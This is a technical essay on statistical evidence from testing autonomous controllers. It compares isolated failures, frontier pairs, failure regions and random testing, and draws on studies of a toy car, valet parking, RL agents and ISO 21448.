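The digital twin in this study simulates a real electric car at 1:16 scale. The evidence that it represents the real car comes from earlier work, which found no statistically significant difference between the steering angles that three networks chose on the real car and in the twin. But the two cars could steer similarly on average and still leave their lanes on different bends. WorldFailBench uses a real humanoid robot only to compare how and at which stage policies fail, and all its frontier pairs come from simulators. Neither study therefore shows how far a simulated frontier lies from the physical one.

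Frontier pairs are well suited to measuring this because a few physical trials can refute each one. A tester would place a real bottle at -60° and at -80° and let the robot try ten times at each angle. If the robot succeeds at both, the tester turns the bottle further until the robot fails, and the extra angle is the simulator's error at that point. Twenty or thirty trials per pair are practical on a robot arm, but scanning the whole range of positions, angles and sizes usually isn't.

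The two scenarios must differ by more than the tester's error in setting them up. If a technician can place an object to within 1 cm, a pair 4 cm apart is testable, but a pair that bisection has narrowed to half a centimetre is not. For cars, building a new road for every bend radius is impractical, but a tester can cross the same frontier by varying another parameter, such as speed. On a test track with a single bend of 25-metre radius, the toy car should hold its lane at 9.5 m/s and leave it at 10.5 m/s.

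## Isolated failures, frontier pairs and failure regions as evidence

A failure that recurs on reruns and in a second simulator is probably real, but how much it should worry an engineer depends on what the tester knows about nearby scenarios.

An isolated failure refutes a claim that the controller never fails, but it could belong to a large failure region or be one of a few odd scenarios. A frontier pair also shows that passing turns into failing between two particular scenarios, but not how far the failures extend. The failing side may be a small pocket, as it is for the toy car on gentle bends, or nearly the whole space, as it is for OpenVLA. An estimated failure region shows how much of the space the failures take up, and weighting it by the operating distribution gives an estimate of the share of real trips that fall in it.

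| Finding | What it shows about the toy car's pocket | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated failure | The car leaves its lane on a 200-metre bend at 15 m/s | one run, once a search has got there |
| Frontier pair | It holds a 215-metre bend at the same speed | up to ten more runs, by bisection |
| Failure region | It fails on bends of about 185 to 215 metres at 14 to 16 m/s, which make up 2% of real driving | hundreds or thousands of runs, plus data on real driving |

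### Forty failures against three

Two controllers come out of testing with different records. Each one fails whenever it enters its failure region and nowhere else.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 40 | 3 |
| Share of trips that enter the failure region | 0.1% | 4% |
| Failed trips per 1,000 | 1 | 40 |

B fails 40 times as often as A, but it would look better on a count of failures found, because that count mostly reflects how long and where the testers searched. A tester could collect another thousand failures from A's failure region without changing how often A fails in use.

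*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of them prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single 5-year bug prevents ten in the same time. A search that rewards only the number or variety of failures gives no extra weight to the 5-year bug.

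Test drives on ordinary roads are more likely to expose B's problem than A's, because they meet each scenario about as often as real drivers do. About one random trip in 25 would expose B's problem, against one in 1,000 for A's. Zhao and colleagues use simple statistical models to compare test drives with deliberately chosen scenarios, and conclude that neither is always better at making a car safer.

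### The share of failures in a search's output

A search's failures divided by its runs should not be treated as a failure rate. The results in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* show why. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an industrial valet parking system in a simulator. A pedestrian steps out from behind an object into the car's path, and the tests vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian sets off. The system fails if the car gets too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast.

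In one comparison, three search methods each ran the same parking system 2,000 times. NSGA-II, the selection algorithm that DeepJanus uses, produced 429 failures (21%), random search produced 89 (4.5%), and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the space, produced 57 (2.9%). Because the system was the same, the 21% mainly shows how strongly NSGA-II steered the search towards failures.

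The 4.5% is more informative because random search spreads its runs evenly over the parameter space, so it estimates the share of that space on which the system fails. An even grid of 15,625 runs gave a similar 3.6%. This share would equal the failure rate in use only if every combination of speeds and timing were equally common in real car parks.

A tester can't correct the 21% afterwards either. Importance sampling requires the probability that the search would pick each scenario, and an evolutionary search doesn't supply it.

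Failure rates also depend on the pass threshold. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that, in visual question answering, search made one model fail up to ten times as often as random testing did. In image captioning, both methods reached a 100% failure rate under the strictest thresholds, probably because those thresholds penalised differences in wording that didn't change the meaning.

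### How well searches cover a failure region

To compare searches by coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first ran the grid and kept its failures as a reference set $Z$. For the set $A$ of failures that a search found, they then computed the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest one in $A$:

$$\mathrm{CID}(A,Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\min_{x \in A}\lVert z - x\rVert$$

A low value means good coverage. For example, reference failures at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line form two regions. A search that finds the failures at 0, 1 and 2 scores $(0+0+0+8+9+10)/6 = 4.5$. One that finds only those at 1 and 11 scores 0.67 because it has reached both regions.

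The study ran every method ten times under three increasingly strict definitions of failure. The fourth method, a diversified NSGA-II, borrows DeepJanus's novelty reward and its replacement of poor candidates with new ones.

| Method | Failures fill 3.6% of the grid | 0.6% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
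| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |

Random search had the best average in every column. NSGA-II's 429 failures lay close together, while the 89 from random search were spread over the region. The results on handwritten digits were similar. The diversified version of NSGA-II closed about half of the gap to random search but never overtook it.

Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. NSGA-II looks for the best trade-offs between its objectives, which here are a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed at the closest point. The best trade-offs are the runs that no other run beats on both objectives. On a plot of distance against speed, they form a curve, whereas the failures fill an area. In the three-dimensional parameter space, they form at most a surface, whereas the failures fill a volume. A search that settles on the surface leaves the rest of the volume uncovered.

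This argument concerns where the search ends up, but the experiment counted every failure each search found, including those it later dropped, so the measured clustering is the better evidence. The surface also matters less when the failure region is thin, because every failure is then close to it. That may be why random search's lead over NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant in the last column (p = 0.084).

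The study's fairly high failure rates give random search an advantage. The digit classifier failed on 18% to 27% of the reference digits, so random tests hit plenty of failures. The grid would miss any pocket smaller than its spacing, and it's already slow for three parameters, taking 43 hours according to one passage of the study and 87 according to another.

NSGA-II found a first failure faster than random search. Under the loosest definition, it needed 1.5 iterations on average and random search needed 5. If an iteration is one generation of 40 runs, the average of 5 looks too high, because random search would hit a 3.6% region within its first 40 runs about three times in four. The averages under the strictest definition, 3.4 and 10, are more plausible.

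Newer comparisons don't overturn the result. *TESTNAV* scores its Pareto search at 0.704 and random search at 0.510, but the score measures how quickly each method finds the best trade-offs, which is what a Pareto search is designed to do. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool had the best coverage of failures in all three driving scenarios. The tool predicts whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one will agree on a scenario, and uses the fast one when it predicts agreement. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. But all the competing set-ups generated their scenarios with the same NSGA-II search, so the comparison can't show whether random tests would have covered more.

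It is unclear how far this applies to DeepJanus, which Sorokin, Safin and Nejati left out because it looks for borders rather than failures. DeepJanus stops pushing a pair once the pair straddles the frontier, so it is probably less prone to concentrate on the worst failures. A tester could measure its coverage in the same way, using neighbouring grid points with opposite outcomes as the reference pairs.

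### From a frontier to trust in the interior

A frontier matters for approval if it justifies trust in scenarios that nobody ran. For the toy car, the inference would be that all the pairs lie along the falling curve, so the car is safe on every bend below it. This needs four premises:

1. The mapped frontier is complete, with no gaps in the curve.
2. No failures lie inside it.
3. The scenario parameters include everything that affects the outcome.
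4. The simulator behaves like the real world.

Finding every border, including the loop around each pocket of failures, would also rule out any other failures inside the outer border, but the tester can't tell from a search whether any borders are missing. In practice, the tester checks the outer border for gaps and needs separate evidence about the interior.

Running the search again with new seeds can help check for gaps. If two runs each find 14 stretches of the border and 10 of these are the same, the capture-recapture formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at about $14 \times 14 / 10 \approx 20$. The two runs found 18 different stretches between them, so they have probably missed one or two. The estimate is too low if both runs miss the same places, as they would if all the seeds were twisty roads.

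The premise about parameters is easy to overlook because the missing parameter doesn't appear in any plot. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) gives a rule for choosing what to vary when testing software that adjusts itself to changing conditions, such as a web application that switches between servers. A tester should vary every input that will vary in use and affect performance, such as the number of users, and hold constant whatever the design fixes. Results won't carry over if the tester fixes something that varies in use, and they will be needlessly pessimistic if the tester varies something that is really fixed.

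Riccio and Tonella tested their car only in clear weather. If rain cut the toy car's limit on sideways acceleration from 4 to 2 m/s², the radius of the tightest bend it could hold at 10 m/s would rise from 25 to 50 metres. The validity domain extends to 3 m/s², so the dry frontier lies outside it, except for the pocket, and the wet frontier lies inside. A tester who never varied the weather would therefore approve a car that fails on valid bends in the rain.

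All four premises have to hold, so doubts about them add up. A tester who is 90% sure of each, with independent reasons for doubt, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

### Hidden pockets and runs without a failure

Random tests are the simplest check for failures inside the frontier. Take a hidden region that covers 0.1% of the scenario space. Each random test misses it with a probability of 0.999, so 1,000 tests all miss it with a probability of

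$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

More than a third of such test campaigns would end without a single failure, even though the region is there.

| Size of the hidden region | Chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of hitting it | Time at three minutes per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.3% | 5% | 998 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 | 6 days |
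| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 | 62 days |

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 passes. If the car failed on a share $p$ of all scenarios, 1,000 random tests would all pass with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p \approx 0.3\%$. So after 1,000 passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of scenarios fail. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The hidden region of 0.1% is below it, so 1,000 passes can't rule it out.

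Unlike the inference from the frontier, this bound holds for failure regions of any number or shape and doesn't require finding a border first. What it bounds depends on where the tests come from. Tests spread evenly over the space bound the share of the space that fails, while tests drawn from the operating distribution bound the share of trips that fail. The toy car's pocket covers 0.4% of the plot and 2% of real driving, so a thousand evenly spread tests would miss it about 2% of the time, and a thousand tests drawn from real driving would miss it about twice in a billion tries.

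Runs from a frontier search don't count towards the 1,000, because the search doesn't pick them at random. Tests that engineers have used to fix the controller don't count either. If a car fails five of 1,000 tests and the engineers retrain its controller until it passes all 1,000, the bound no longer applies and they need a new random set.

With a signed score, the tester can conclude more from the same runs. Mandrioli and Maggio use scenario theory, a method from control engineering that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In their example, a typical result is that the software recovers from a server failure in under 42 seconds on average in 97% of cases, with 95% confidence. By the formula above, this takes 99 random tests, the worst of which gives the 42 seconds. Likewise, if the worst score in 1,000 random lane-keeping runs is +0.2 metres, the tester can say with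 95% confidence that the car keeps at least 0.2 metres of room on 99.7% of trips.

Zhao and colleagues point out that covering every category of scenario shows which parts of the space the tests have reached, but by itself gives no information about the remaining risk of a crash. They add that a tester can still estimate that risk by weighting the scenarios according to how often they occur, both within and between categories.

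For example, a tester runs 500 random tests on sharp bends, which make up 2% of trips, and 500 on other trips. The car fails 25 of the tests on sharp bends and none of the others. Sharp bends then contribute $5\% \times 2\% = 0.1\%$ to the overall failure rate. The 500 passes show only that the failure rate on other trips is below about 0.6%, and because those are 98% of trips, they could contribute up to about 0.6% to the overall rate. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from other trips, even though the car passed every test there, and the next 500 tests should go to them.

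### The case for isolated failures

When failures are rare and the space has many dimensions, neither mapping nor random testing is practical. In DeepMind's *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five agents trained to keep a simulated human body standing. Each episode starts from a random standing posture and fails if the body falls. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

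The body has 21 degrees of freedom, so a grid with only two values for each would have about 2.1 million points. Testing them all would take two months at the simulator's speed, and so coarse a grid would reveal hardly anything. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than it took to train the agent.

Their solution trains a network on episodes from weaker versions of the agent, taken from earlier in training, which fell much more often. The network learns to predict the chance of a fall from the starting posture. To find a failure in the finished agent, the search draws a batch of random postures, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent falls. The second test was a car in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure and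 the track varied from episode to episode. The table gives the median of five agents for each task.

| | Standing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided search | 33 | 5 |
| Median speed-up in finding one failure | 3,100 times | 198 times |
| Speed-up in estimating the failure rate | 34 times | 14 times |

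The gain in computing time is smaller but still large. For the standing agent, random testing took 77 hours on average, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

The last row covers a harder task, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The estimator draws postures from the normal distribution and keeps each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. It weights each fall by the inverse of that probability, so a fall from a posture with a predicted chance of 1%, which is kept with probability 0.1, counts ten times. It then averages these counts over the kept postures and multiplies by the overall share of postures kept, which removes the bias.

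Estimating the standing agent's failure rate this way took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing, whereas finding a single fall took 33. Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap between 15,000 and 33 to coverage, because a failure search can stop after one failure but an estimate of the rate has to sample all the kinds of failure. If the predictor gave a low chance of falling to a posture from which the agent does fall, the estimator would rarely test that posture and its estimate would usually be too low.

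The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. In case this is wrong, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random testing and relying on its results whenever it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

An isolated failure is also more informative than a clean record. Another experiment compared 50 versions of the standing agent. With random testing, 36 of them hadn't fallen by the end of the evaluation, so a tester would have had no basis for choosing among them. The guided estimates exposed the weak versions quickly and led to an agent more than three times as reliable.

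Stored failures lose their value over time, however. Uesato and colleagues also replayed the starting postures that had caused falls during training. This usually found a new failure much faster than random testing, but one of the five agents had learned to handle every stored posture and still fell from others. A controller that passes on its stored failures may therefore have learned to handle only those cases.

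There is a good case for starting with isolated failures and investigating further only where it matters. A valid failure that recurs is reason enough to hold back a controller that isn't supposed to fail. If the engineer needs to know the cause, bisecting towards a known pass takes about ten runs and yields a frontier pair. The engineer needs far more runs only to estimate how often the controller will fail.

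A list of isolated failures is weakest as evidence that a controller is safe. If a strong search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have looked in the wrong places, and nobody can calculate how likely each explanation is. A thousand passes on randomly sampled scenarios are a less demanding test, but they give an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

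### What ISO 21448 asks about unsafe situations

Riccio and Tonella said their frontier could help with ISO/PAS 21448, a preliminary specification from 2019 that ISO replaced in 2022 with a full standard, ISO 21448. The standard deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for example because the software misinterprets a scene or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

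ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, changing the system if necessary, and has to show by testing and analysis that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't require that a car never fail, and it leaves the choice of test methods largely to the manufacturer.

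Each kind of finding helps with a different part of this:

- An isolated failure turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.
- A frontier pair helps to identify the triggering condition, which is the standard's term for the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. For the pocket, it would point to the radius of the bend.
- A failure region, weighted by the operating distribution, shows how large the risk from a known hazard is.
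- Random tests from the operating distribution limit the risk from hazards that nobody has found.

According to Riccio and Tonella, the 2019 text also requires countermeasures against unsafe situations that are plausible. Their check against highway design rules can't establish plausibility, because it shows only whether a road is legal, and a legal road can still be so rare that its risk is acceptable. The toy car's pocket of failures, by contrast, lies on legal bends that make up 2% of driving, so a manufacturer couldn't call it implausible and would have to retrain the car or limit its speed there.

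The unknown hazards take the most testing. To show with 95% confidence that they affect fewer than one trip in 100,000, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 random trips without a failure, which would take 20 months to simulate on one machine at three minutes each. Uesato and colleagues consider a company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million good miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its cars are worth deploying.
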